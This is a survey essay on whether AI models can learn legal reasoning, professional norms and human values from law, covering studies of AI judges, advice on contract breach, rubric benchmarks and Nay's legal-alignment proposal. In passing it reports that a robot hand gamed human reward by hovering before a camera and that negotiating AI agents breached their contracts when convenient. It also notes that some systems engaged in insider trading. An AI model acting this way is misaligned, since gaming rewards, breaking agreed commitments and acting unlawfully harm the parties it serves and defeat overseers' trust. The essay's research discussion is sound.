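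*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more optimistic about what models can simulate. It compares three models with people on a set of legal questions. The models' answers were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points away from the average human answer, and the typical person's were 21 to 23 points away. Like Arbel's comparison of average ratings, this is a lenient test, because the answers of a model that had learned the average would be close to zero points away from it.

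The remaining explanation is that the second stage of training suppressed the balance. Raters or automatic checks in that stage may reward answers that follow instructions and are easy to defend, and "the notice was a day late" is easier to defend than "it was late, but not by enough to matter". If so, a model should be less rigid before the second stage than after it, and models from different developers should differ even though they were first trained on much the same text. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, did find very large differences between models in their advice on breaking a contract.

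The newest models were the most faithful to the law in the car-accident case, but this doesn't clearly support the explanation, because newer models are also better at applying the law and the experiment can't separate obedience from competence. Both studies tested only models that had finished training. The direct test would be to give Katz and Zamir's cases to one model before and after its second stage of training, which is possible with some open models. Until someone does this, the weaker version of Posner's explanation fits the results best, but later training could be responsible for much of the rigidity.

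### Stronger and weaker advocates

Formalism can settle a case only if the law gives an answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, examined cases in which the law arguably gave none. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning before the answer.

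In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random. A judge model that decided purely on the merits would therefore let each advocate win about half the time. For two advocates who won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, the measure of persuadability is

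*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate always wins.

Every set-up was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won on average between 58 and about 70 per cent of trials, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63 to 90 per cent of trials. The figure was 90 per cent with DeepSeek's chat model as judge and about 67 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro using the longer reasoning allowance.

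A low score is not always good. A judge model may resist a skilled advocate because it has analysed the case well, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and decides on irrelevant grounds, such as the order of the arguments. GPT-5-nano, a small model run with minimal reasoning, had the lowest score for the most unequal pair. After further tests, Suttle and Lillis conclude that an inability to tell arguments apart may explain some of the low scores.

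The researchers also tested whether stronger advocates won by making better points or by presenting them better. In half of the material, they gave the advocate models a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If weak advocates lose because they overlook the best points, the summaries should have narrowed the gap with stronger advocates. For most judge models, average persuadability changed by less than three percentage points, which suggests that presentation matters a good deal.

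No human judges decided these trials, so we don't know whether the models were unusually easy to sway. Better advocates presumably sway human judges too, since clients pay more for some barristers than for others. Still, the results show that models can be rigid in one kind of case and open to persuasion in another. GPT-5 always reached the same legal answer in the car-accident case. Its close relative GPT-5.1, deciding a case that divides appeal judges, sided with the better advocate in 68 to 73 per cent of the most unequal contests. A decision-maker with a settled ranking of values could rely on it when the law doesn't determine the answer. These models' values seem less settled than their consistency on easy questions suggests.

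Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model occasionally ruled against the side its reasoning had favored, which human judges seldom do. In his lecture, Posner raised the same worry about AI judges: "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions."

### One set of values or many

So far the judges have served as a single benchmark, although they often disagreed. In *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano of Nîmes University asks whether pooling many judges' rulings in one dataset hides consistent differences between the judges. He collected 18,937 French appeal court rulings from 2007 to 2017 on where children should live after their parents separate. A child may live with the mother, the father or each in turn. The Civil Code lists considerations such as earlier arrangements, the child's wishes and each parent's capacities, but doesn't rank them.

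Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts of each case and trained simpler programs to predict the outcome. These were a general model trained on all the judges' cases and specialist models each trained on a single judge's cases. The best specialists reached an F1 of 92.85 per cent, compared with 82.63 for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much training data. Specialists did worse on other judges' cases. Zambrano concludes that individual judges have stable patterns that don't transfer to their colleagues.

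The ten-point gap overstates the effect, because it compares the best specialist models with a general model that covered every judge. Some judges are also easier to predict than others. Children went to live with their mother in 67 per cent of the rulings, and any specialist model would score well on a judge who chose the mother in nearly every case. Judges in different courts also see different families. In Agen, about 30 per cent of rulings favoured the father, compared with 16 per cent in Paris, and the data alone can't establish whether the judges or the parents account for the difference. Zambrano chose this area of law because it leaves judges so much freedom, so the differences are probably smaller in other areas.

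He would have preferred to give different judges exactly the same file, but thought this impractical because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. The experiments that Posner and Saran repeated did essentially that. Even in the car-accident case, which supposedly had a clear answer, federal judges split almost evenly. This supports Zambrano's claim that the result can depend on the judge, but it doesn't show that each judge follows stable values, because we can't tell from one ruling per judge whether it reflects a settled view or a mistake.

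If judges have different values, pooling those values can create a pattern that none of the judges holds. For example, three judges might each decide the same number of custody disputes and rank three considerations differently.

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | earlier arrangement | child's wishes | parent's capacities |
| B | child's wishes | parent's capacities | earlier arrangement |
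| C | parent's capacities | earlier arrangement | child's wishes |

Judges A and C put the earlier arrangement ahead of the child's wishes, so it prevails in two thirds of the pooled cases where the two conflict. The child's wishes prevail over the parent's capacities equally often, as do the parent's capacities over the earlier arrangement, so the majority's ranking is circular. A program could learn this pattern and predict decisions as well as anyone can without knowing the judge, but the pattern doesn't reflect a coherent set of values, even though each of the three judges has one.

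When the answer is a number, the average can also be one that no judge would choose. If half of a group of judges would impose four years and half would impose eight, the average is six. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* uses the average sentence of 123 retired judges as its benchmark when comparing their sentences with those chosen by GPT, Gemini and Claude in two fictional cases.

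## Lawyers' unwritten professional norms and advice on breach of contract

Most disputes never reach a judge. A client asks a lawyer what to do, and the lawyer answers in private. Clients often ask whether to break a contract because a better deal has come along. For *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus put this question to five AI systems and collected 158,388 answers. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time. On the same facts, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it in 3.9 per cent of cases.

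### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose a carpenter agrees to build shelves for a café for $3,000. Before he starts, a hotel offers him $5,000 for a job in the same week. The café could get the same shelves from another carpenter for $4,000. If he takes the hotel's job, a court would normally make him pay expectation damages, the sum that puts the café where it would have been if he had kept his promise. Here that is $1,000, the extra cost of hiring the other carpenter. He is still $1,000 better off than if he had built the shelves, the hotel gets its work done, and the café pays a net $3,000, as agreed.

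Economists call this an efficient breach. If *G* is what the breaking party gains before paying damages and *D* is what the other party loses, a breach is efficient when

*G* > *D*.

In the example, *G* is $2,000 and *D* is $1,000.

Richard Posner, a judge and the father of Eric Posner, developed Holmes's view of contracts, calling a contract "an option to perform or pay" and denying that breach is wrongful. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin answers that a deliberate breach usurps the other party's autonomy, and that damages alone can't remedy this. The café wanted shelves and never agreed to let the carpenter choose between building them and sending a cheque. Parisi, Porat and Bix (2024), in *Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, point out that economists have usually treated all efficient breaches alike, regardless of motive or how the gains are divided. Many people would judge the carpenter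 less harshly if he had left to repair a hospital roof.

### Same facts, opposite advice

In the baseline condition, Rizner and Krzus did not tell the model to act as an attorney. In other runs, they told it to act as the client's attorney or added a liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract. The table shows the percentage of baseline answers that recommended breach and the percentage-point change with each variation.

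| Model | Baseline | Cast as attorney | With damages clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | no change | no room to rise |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | −21.0 | +19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9 | +24.4 | +18.1 |

The damages clause raised the rate by an average of 8.9 points across all the systems. Earlier experiments by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan found the same tendency in people, who see a price for breach as permission to breach.

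The gap between the models most likely comes from the second stage of training. Rizner and Krzus likewise suggest that the models have different "normative guardrails". Arithmetic doesn't explain the gap, because every model correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001 in the study's scenario. Differences in training text probably don't explain it either. The developers don't disclose all their training data, but it is safe to assume that they used much of the same public text. If so, that text doesn't determine whether a model advises breach, which is unsurprising when it includes both Posner and Shiffrin.

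They also describe choosing a model as choosing between philosophies of contract. This may read too much into the numbers, because "should he break the contract?" can mean "would it pay?" or "would it be right?". GPT-5 may have answered one question and Claude Opus 4.1 the other. Asking the two questions separately would show whether the models differ on contracts or only interpreted the client's question differently.

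Rizner and Krzus call the attorney role unstable because it moved the models in opposite directions, but it also brought two of them closer together. Adding the changes to the baseline rates gives about 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 50 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which narrows the gap between them from 67 points to 22. Perhaps both models had learned from similar texts that a lawyer neither rules out a breach nor recommends one automatically. But the role may just have made them less decided, and it had no effect on GPT-5.

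Advising against breach is different from keeping one's own contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents negotiated contracts and then had to carry them out, but tended to breach them when it was convenient. Forbidding breach in the prompt made it less common, but often substantially reduced what the agents gained from their contracts.

We can't say which model advises most like a good lawyer without knowing how often good lawyers recommend breach on such facts and what changes their minds. The carpenter's lawyer would probably ask whether the café gives him regular work, how fast news of a breach would spread in his trade, and whether anyone would sue over $1,000. The American Bar Association's model rules allow a lawyer to raise moral, economic and social considerations with a client, but don't specify how much weight each deserves.

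### Tacit knowledge and situation sense

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. In an earlier book he used the example of a cyclist, who keeps her balance by steering towards the side on which she is starting to fall. For a given tilt, the curve she has to ride depends on her speed:

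curvature ∝ 1 / speed².

At half the speed, the curve must be four times as tight. Few cyclists know this formula, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

A program could still learn the formula from camera recordings of tilt, speed and curvature over enough rides, even though no cyclist had ever stated it. A norm that nobody has put into words may therefore be learnable if people's conduct leaves a record of it.

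In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn described something similar, which he called "situation sense". It is an experienced lawyer's or judge's grasp of the type of situation behind a dispute, including how people in that line of business behave and what solution would work for them. Llewellyn thought it helped make appeal decisions predictable where doctrine alone would not. A lawyer with situation sense would recognise the carpenter as a small tradesman with a local reputation. She might advise him to keep his promise and a grain dealer to break one, even if the sums were the same.

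Some professional duties are in writing, which makes it easier to see how much they leave out. For example, the American Bar Association's model rules on candour to the court require a lawyer to disclose any binding authority she knows to be directly adverse to her client if the other side hasn't. Suppose the man with the toy cars is fighting his fine, and his lawyer finds that the state's highest court once treated a motorised wheelbarrow as a vehicle under another city's ban. Lawyers could debate whether this decision is directly adverse. In 1949 the association's ethics committee suggested asking, among other things, whether a judge might feel misled by the lawyer's silence, but answering that also takes judgment.

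Many experienced lawyers would cite the wheelbarrow case and distinguish it, partly because a judge who finds it on her own will trust them less next time. Others, just as honest, would leave it out as too remote. A legal dataset can contain the text of the duty of candour and decisions that punish lawyers for flouting it. But it will contain few examples of lawyers getting such borderline calls right, because courts seldom write about an omission that misled nobody.

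### Confidentiality as missing data

The record of lawyers' advice is even thinner. Lawyers must keep their clients' information confidential, and courts can't normally force them to reveal what they advised. Negotiations take place in private, and settlements often include a promise of secrecy. This problem goes beyond the selection effects in the European Court's data, because the advice usually stays secret even when a case ends in a published judgment.

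Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that the published material comes mostly from judges. Many popular datasets consist of judgments, so the programs trained on them are models of judges even when they are meant for lawyers. A judge owes the public a correct and fair decision, whereas a lawyer's main duty is to her client. A model trained on breach-of-contract judgments could learn what the carpenter would have to pay the café, but not whether a good lawyer would have advised him against the breach.

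Valvoda and colleagues think automating lawyers is less problematic than automating judges, partly because success is easier to measure. They count a lawyer's argument as successful if it persuades judges and other lawyers. Persuasiveness may be a good measure of advocacy, but it is a poor measure of whether a lawyer follows professional norms, since a lawyer who conceals the wheelbarrow case may be more persuasive as a result.

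Another of their reasons is that law firms compete and choose their own tools, so power is less likely to end up in one place. They add that one or two providers could still come to dominate the market. If most firms then relied on a model that behaved as GPT-5 did in the breach study's baseline, suppliers would get the same advice to break contracts whenever doing so was profitable, and their customers would have less reason to rely on contracts.

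Briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file in court, could supply some of the missing evidence. Many American briefs are public, so a researcher could count how often lawyers disclosed the adverse precedents that the court later relied on. The researcher would learn something about how candid lawyers are in practice, but nothing about the advice they give clients in private.

### Norms that leave a trace

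A model can learn much of a practice that leaves a visible trace. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of English legal and administrative text, including text from the Board of Immigration Appeals, an American tribunal that publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. They masked the words that referred to the applicant and trained a small language model to predict from a single paragraph whether the tribunal had concealed the name. The model reached an F1 score of about 80 per cent.

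To find out what the model had learned, the researchers took short biographies from another dataset and added one sentence to each. The model became more likely to predict initials when the sentence mentioned seeking asylum or having suffered torture, and less likely when it mentioned a criminal offence. This is good evidence on the second of the four tests, recovering the rule, because changing one fact moved the prediction in the right direction.

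However, the pattern matches a federal regulation that protects information about asylum and torture claims and allows disclosure in criminal proceedings, so the model may have recovered a rule that officials had already written down. The match is imperfect, because the words the researchers found most closely associated with initials included signs of criminal proceedings, as well as many general legal terms.

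Two other experiments come closer to testing unwritten judgment. American courts sometimes let people sue as "Jane Doe" after weighing factors such as how personal the subject is. Henderson and colleagues took about 500 paragraphs containing such a pseudonym and made 100 versions of each with ordinary names. Relative to the ordinary names, a model trained on their collection scored the pseudonym higher than a standard model did, even after they adjusted for the trained model's general tendency to predict "Jane Doe" more often.

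Henderson and colleagues also compared two agencies that decide disability claims. The agency for injured federal workers named a doctor in about 26 per cent of its decisions, and the agency for veterans did so in 0.36 per cent. They connect this difference with fraud by doctors, which is more common in workers' compensation and gives the public a reason to know the doctors' names. A program could learn the difference from the decisions, but the explanation came from the researchers.

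Contracts also preserve traces of private negotiations. In *Generative Gap Filling*, researchers hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance, and law students and lawyers did only slightly better. Language models given the rest of the contract were right nearly nine times in ten. When the models were given only a contract's title, their answers seemed to reflect what such contracts usually provide, so they did barely better than chance on one unusual contract with an artist.

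Knowing what people in a trade usually agree on is a large part of what Llewellyn called situation sense, so this is the strongest evidence that models can acquire some of it from text. It also fits the idea that records matter more than explicit statements, since a contract shows what the parties agreed to even if nobody wrote down why. But the text of a contract doesn't include a lawyer's advice on whether to perform or breach it.

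### A test of fiduciary duty

Nay, who argued in *Law Informs Code* that AI systems should learn human values from law, tested a professional duty more directly. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, trustee or company director, must act in the interests of the person she serves. Courts work out the meaning of this standard case by case. For *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) began with more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and built a test from them in four steps.

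1. He selected the 1,000 opinions that discussed the duty most extensively.
2. An OpenAI language model, text-davinci-003, split each opinion into a series of situations and actions, and labelled the court's view of each action as positive, negative or unsure.
3. The same model reviewed its own output, which left just over 500 opinions with a median of seven actions each.
4. Three language models read each situation and action without the label and predicted it. Nay scored only the actions with a positive or negative label, about half of each.

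| Model | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 78 |
| text-davinci-002 | 73 |
| curie | 27 |

Always giving the same answer would score about 50 per cent. The models could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct, so choosing at random among the three answers would score 33 per cent.

These models date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are out of date, but the problems with the test would affect newer models too. The model that scored best had also generated the labels, so it may have done well partly because it agreed with itself, and paralegals had not finished checking the labels when the paper appeared. Some of the descriptions also reveal the answer. In Nay's example, one action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the label is negative. A reader who knows nothing about fiduciaries could guess that label from the word "failed", much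 as hindsight affected how the facts were described in the human-rights judgments. Some of the facts in the example are also only the plaintiffs' allegations.

Even with perfect labels, the test would cover only conduct that ended in a lawsuit. An adviser who turns down a commission because it might bias her judgment is a good fiduciary, but her decision won't produce a court opinion.

### What lawyers put in a rubric

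Researchers can get around confidentiality by paying lawyers to judge answers to invented or anonymous problems. The usual tool is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, recruited professionals who wrote 500 legal tasks based on their own work, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. A criterion can add or subtract up to ten points. In its basic form, the score for one answer is

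score = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / (sum of the positive *w*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is the number of points for criterion *i*, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

A rubric for the carpenter's question might give nine points for calculating the damages correctly, six for warning about legal costs and three for mentioning his reputation. An answer that met only the first two criteria would score 15/18, or 0.83.

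The best models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, scored about 0.50 on all the legal tasks and 0.37 on the hardest 250. Akyürek and colleagues chose those 250 because the tested models had done worst on them, which partly explains the low score. Stronger models have since appeared. A language model did the grading, and two of the three candidate graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

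The researchers required each criterion to be true or false and objective enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer meets it. This makes the scores reliable, but it favours whatever lawyers can state in advance. A criterion can check whether an answer mentions the effect on the carpenter's reputation, but not whether it gives his reputation the weight it deserves, because lawyers would disagree about that. Yet that judgment is closer to what he is paying for. An answer that mentions his reputation only in its last line gets the same three points as one that builds the advice around it.

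Other rubrics have the same limitation. *PLawBench* (2026) defines its professional norms category as adherence to legal and ethical standards. *LexRubric* (2026) uses 12,337 criteria for 649 Chinese legal tasks, an average of 19 per task, but still warns that its scores can't fully replace professional review.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics miss part of what lawyers know. They took 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as revising a clause in a client's favour, and prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write a good, a middling and a weak answer to each. Practising attorneys scored answers with an expert's rubric and also picked the better answer from pairs. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

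| Measure | Rubric | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of individual judgments that favoured the intended answer | 0.542 | 0.669 |

Comparing pairs also took less than half the time. The lawyers evidently noticed differences in quality that earned no points under the rubrics, much as Polanyi would have expected.

The two rows are consistent because the researchers pooled the lawyers' comparisons, which makes the group's verdict on quality much more dependable than one lawyer's impression. A single comparison was right only 67 per cent of the time, but the researchers had about 17 for each pair of answers. If the errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93 per cent of the time.

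The result also depends on how the researchers created the differences in quality. Their prompts may mainly have changed the answers' organisation and style, which a reader notices at once. A rubric might do better at catching a well-written answer that gets the law wrong. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these rubrics and this way of varying quality.

Developers already use such comparisons in the second stage of training, so a model could learn some of lawyers' tacit judgment from them without anyone putting it into words. But the comparisons don't include reasons. As Yang and colleagues note, they are harder to audit than a rubric, so it would be hard to tell whether the lawyers had rewarded sound advice or a confident tone.

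A researcher could show lawyers two replies to the carpenter, one advising him to keep his promise and the other to break it, and ask which is better. The researcher could then change the story so that the café gives him half his work or the hotel offers $20,000. The points at which most lawyers changed their choice would show how much they think a good customer is worth, without exposing any real client's secrets.

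## The proposal to teach AI systems human values from law

Some researchers hope that AI systems in general, not only those that answer legal questions, could learn human values from law. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) makes a detailed case for this. It starts from the problem that many systems learn by adjusting their behaviour to earn a numerical reward, and no reward covers everything people care about. In one of its examples, researchers were training a robot hand to grasp a ball, and a person watching through a camera rewarded each apparent success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. Like the networks that ignored an applicant's age, it had learned a shortcut that its training didn't penalise.

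Lawmakers have a similar problem, as Hart pointed out, and so do people who write contracts. Law uses standards, methods of interpretation and courts to fill the gaps they leave. Nay wants AI systems to learn from these methods and the record of their use.

### From court records to an agent's choices

Suppose the man with the toy cars puts an AI agent in charge of his prices, bookings and advertising and tells it to earn as much as it can. An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Under Nay's proposal, the agent's language model trains on statutes, judgments, contracts and other legal text. Software also converts some of this text into examples, each with a situation (or state), an action and a value. A judgment for the injured pedestrian might provide the state "children are driving toy cars among walkers", the action "let the cars run at full speed" and a negative value.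 Nay thinks legal text could supply millions or even billions of such examples.

They could help in two ways. Contract law has methods for working out what people mean by incomplete instructions, so it can help to define the reward. Public law, such as criminal law, can limit what the agent may do to everyone else. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* in state *s* that maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*), provided that *a* is in *L*(*s*),

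where *R* is the reward and *L*(*s*) is the set of lawful actions. If the law entered the formula only as a fine subtracted from *R*, the agent would run the cars in the park whenever the takings exceeded the expected fine, as Holmes's bad man would.

Nobody can write out *L*(*s*) in full when the law sets a standard such as reasonable care. Nay therefore wants systems to learn standards from the many cases that apply them. A model could learn little from one judgment about how fast a toy car may go near pedestrians, but thousands of judgments about bicycles, dogs and delivery carts might let it generalise to toy cars. His test of fiduciary duty was an early attempt to measure this kind of learning.

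The next step is to add feedback from legal experts. An agent that learns only from stored examples may overrate an action that hardly anyone in the record tried, and nothing in the record will correct it. For this reason, Nay considers it promising to combine historical legal data with human feedback. He also says that the answers come ultimately from court opinions but, "short of that", are "elicited from legal experts". This amounts to admitting that some of what a system needs exists only in experts' minds until somebody asks them, which is a large concession because the written record was supposed to be law's main advantage. Relying on experts also brings back the difficulties with unwritten norms, including lawyers' disagreements and the gaps in their rubrics.

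Finally, someone has to validate the result. Nay suggests an alignment benchmark with tasks such as finding relevant law, passing the bar exam, analysing contracts and identifying bills that affect a company. He reports rapid progress on some of them. When researchers set models to find 80 per cent of the important clauses in a contract, 8.2 per cent of the passages a 2018 model picked out were correct, compared with 44.0 per cent for a 2021 model. But these tasks measure legal skill, which a dishonest lawyer can also have.

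### Why Nay prefers law to ethics

Several companies and scholars have proposed building ethics into AI systems instead. Nay objects that it is unclear whose ethics these would be. The usual sources are the developers' own beliefs, surveys, and situations that people have labelled as right or wrong, and he argues that none of these provides an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences. Legislatures do, and voters can change the result. If two people disagree about whether the toy-car business was careless, a court can give a final answer, but no institution can settle whether it was immoral.

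He also sees a safety benefit, because teaching a system what one person wants may make it better at gaining power for that person, and he thinks teaching it public law is less likely to do so.

Nay's argument from democracy is stronger for some parts of law than for others. Elected legislatures pass statutes, but a statute usually states a standard in a few words. The examples of how to apply it come from judgments, many of them written by unelected federal judges. Statutes therefore have the stronger democratic backing but are less useful for learning standards. A court's final answer can also be wrong, as Hart showed by comparing the court to an official scorer. Nay accepts that law partly reflects historical accidents of political power and is not a perfect summary of what citizens want. He claims only that it is the most legitimate source available. This is plausible if the alternative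 is a list of principles that a company writes privately, but less so if the company consults the public carefully.

### Rules and precedents as training material

Nay treats law mainly as a source of content. Caputo is more interested in how judges combine rules with precedents, because he thinks AI developers face the same task. A judge with a new case looks for the relevant rule, studies how earlier courts applied it and extends the pattern. A language model similarly responds to a new prompt by extending patterns from its training data. Several extensions may fit the earlier cases or training data equally well. The choice between them then depends on justice, policy or principle for a judge, and for a model on alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human requests and values.

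Developers already have rough equivalents of both legal sources. Written principles resemble statutes, and the collections of decided examples that other researchers are building resemble precedents. Caputo now works with a University of Washington group that is building one of these collections. He argues that principles and examples should be used together, because each application of a rule makes its meaning more definite and limits what later decision-makers can do with it.

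For example, suppose a chatbot's developers instruct it to "respect privacy", and a user asks who runs an anonymous account that reviews restaurants. The principle alone doesn't settle whether the chatbot should answer. Suppose the developers have also recorded two decisions: the chatbot should refuse to unmask an employee who criticises her boss, but it should help a woman find out who is impersonating her. From these examples alone, the difference could lie in the topic, the user's sex or the harm to the user. Read together with the principle, they suggest that people may keep their names private unless they use anonymity to harm someone. That favours refusing to name the restaurant critic. This reading is still a choice, because someone else might conclude that only criticism of employers deserves protection, but the principle makes most other explanations irrelevant.

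The comparison between precedent and training data is weaker than this example suggests. Caputo himself notes that precedent matters because it makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with. Training data doesn't bind a model in this way. A ruling by the highest court affects a model more than a blog post does only if it appears more often in the data or the developers give it more weight. Later judges can also use a judge's reasons, while a chatbot's answer normally disappears when the conversation ends. A collection of decided examples would solve the second problem, and it would also solve the first if it recorded which decisions prevail over others. Somebody would then have to run what amounts to a small court system.

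### Law as a minimum

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) have since surveyed the wider field in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They distinguish three ways of using law. Developers can make systems comply with its content, have them apply its methods of interpretation, or copy its structures, such as the duties an agent owes to the person she represents. Besides training on legal text, developers could put legal requirements into a system's instructions, block unlawful actions with filters, or let the system look up current statutes. Looking up statutes would help because a system that had learned only from old judgments could miss a new statute that had taken effect but that no court had yet applied.

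One objection is that law permits much that is wrong. The toy-car agent could lawfully double its prices for a parent whose child has started to cry. Kolt and colleagues agree that law covers only a small part of a community's values, and they reply that it should serve as a "lower bound", which other methods would supplement. This is a good defense of their own proposal but is less helpful to Nay's, because a lower bound leaves out much of what people value, and the rest has to come from the ethical sources that he considered less legitimate.

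Even as a minimum standard, the law is sometimes too strict. A driver may have good reason to break the speed limit on the way to a hospital. Kolt and colleagues mention legal defences for such emergencies, and add that lawmakers usually expect only partial enforcement. A car that never exceeded the limit could therefore disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers quietly accept. They also see value in civil disobedience and worry about systems that could never resist a law. But if a system may break the law for a good enough reason, its developers need to decide which reasons are good enough.

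The same difficulty arises with unjust laws. A system that learned faithfully from American law before Brown v. Board of Education might have defended segregation. Kolt and colleagues answer that a well-aligned system must refuse to obey laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a lawful tax that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it. Letting a system choose which laws to obey could undermine the equal application of law, so they suggest international human rights as a possible check.

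One advantage of this check is that people outside the AI companies wrote it. However, human rights treaties contain some of the broadest standards in law. Whether the tax unfairly discriminates, for example, depends on how one weighs the interests involved. The check therefore protects against the worst laws, which people mostly agree on, but leaves closer cases to whoever applies the treaty.

### Different readings of the same principle

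Legal texts leave room for disagreement even when they look precise. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the written principles that developers give to AI systems. It opens with a dialogue in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. Passengers told the model that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple asked for the lobby, it locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It eventually interpreted the same rule differently and let them out, because longer confinement might do more harm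 than good.

How a model interprets a principle can affect training. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a model revises its answers using principles picked at random. A model then judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and these judgments are used to train the final system. If two models interpret a principle differently, the choice of judging model will affect what the system learns.

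The researchers adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its model Claude into rules for answers. Five open language models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judged whether a chatbot's answers in real conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, the five models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For two of these, they did not all agree in more than 85 per cent. One requires an answer to recognise a right to equality, and the other to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

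Unanimity is a strict measure. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual answer 13 per cent of the time, they would disagree in about half of the conversations. If they tossed coins instead, they would disagree in 94 per cent. Agreement on the two worst rules was therefore close to chance, unless one judge dissented almost every time.

He and colleagues also measured disagreement by entropy,

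*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of judges who give answer *y*. With five judges, *H* is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers then tried two remedies from law. The first was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, using 12 methods based on legal theories and canons, which are conventional guides to reading statutes. One method was to read the rule narrowly, and another was to read it broadly in light of its purpose. The researchers tested the five rules with the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. Entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no method. Many of the methods lowered entropy for some rules, but only a few lowered it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

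Allowing fewer methods can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that in theory it can't. Suppose eight methods favour "yes" and two favour "no", which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If a developer keeps only two methods from each side, entropy rises to 1 bit. In He et al.'s data, adding a method to a set often reduced entropy. Canons promote agreement only if someone chooses them well, and Llewellyn listed pairs of canons that support opposite conclusions.

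The second remedy was to reword the rules, the way a government agency clarifies a vague statute. A program proposed small changes and kept those that reduced disagreement. The table gives average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
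| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it obviously complies with the new wording. But the revisions don't clarify what counts as torture or an invasion of privacy, which is what courts argue about. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. A lawyer might well disagree, because a duty to speak out against slavery demands much more than a duty not to endorse it.

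The figures also come from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, applying the 12 methods in turn, so they don't show whether different models would agree on the new rules. The five models disagreed about the equality rule in more than 85 per cent of conversations, but the choice of method hardly changed Qwen's answers (entropy of at most 0.029). Most of the disagreement about this rule therefore seems to come from differences between the models, and testing a revision on only one model could easily miss it. He and colleagues also warn that consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author intended.

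Kolt and colleagues answer the objection about ambiguity with the fair point that ambiguity affects every instruction in ordinary language. A company's own principles are no clearer than a statute, and usually have fewer worked examples. But courts rely on more than canons for consistency. When judges disagree, a higher court can choose one reading and require lower courts to follow it. Developers who borrow the canons would still need someone with the authority to make that choice.

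### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Even a system that always found the right reading might not follow it. Kolt and colleagues distinguish legal capability, how well a system does legal tasks, from compliance, whether it obeys the law while doing other things, such as writing an advertisement or hiring staff. They say most tests measure capability, and that some systems have already engaged in insider trading. The negotiating agents that broke their own contracts when doing so benefited them are another example of noncompliance.

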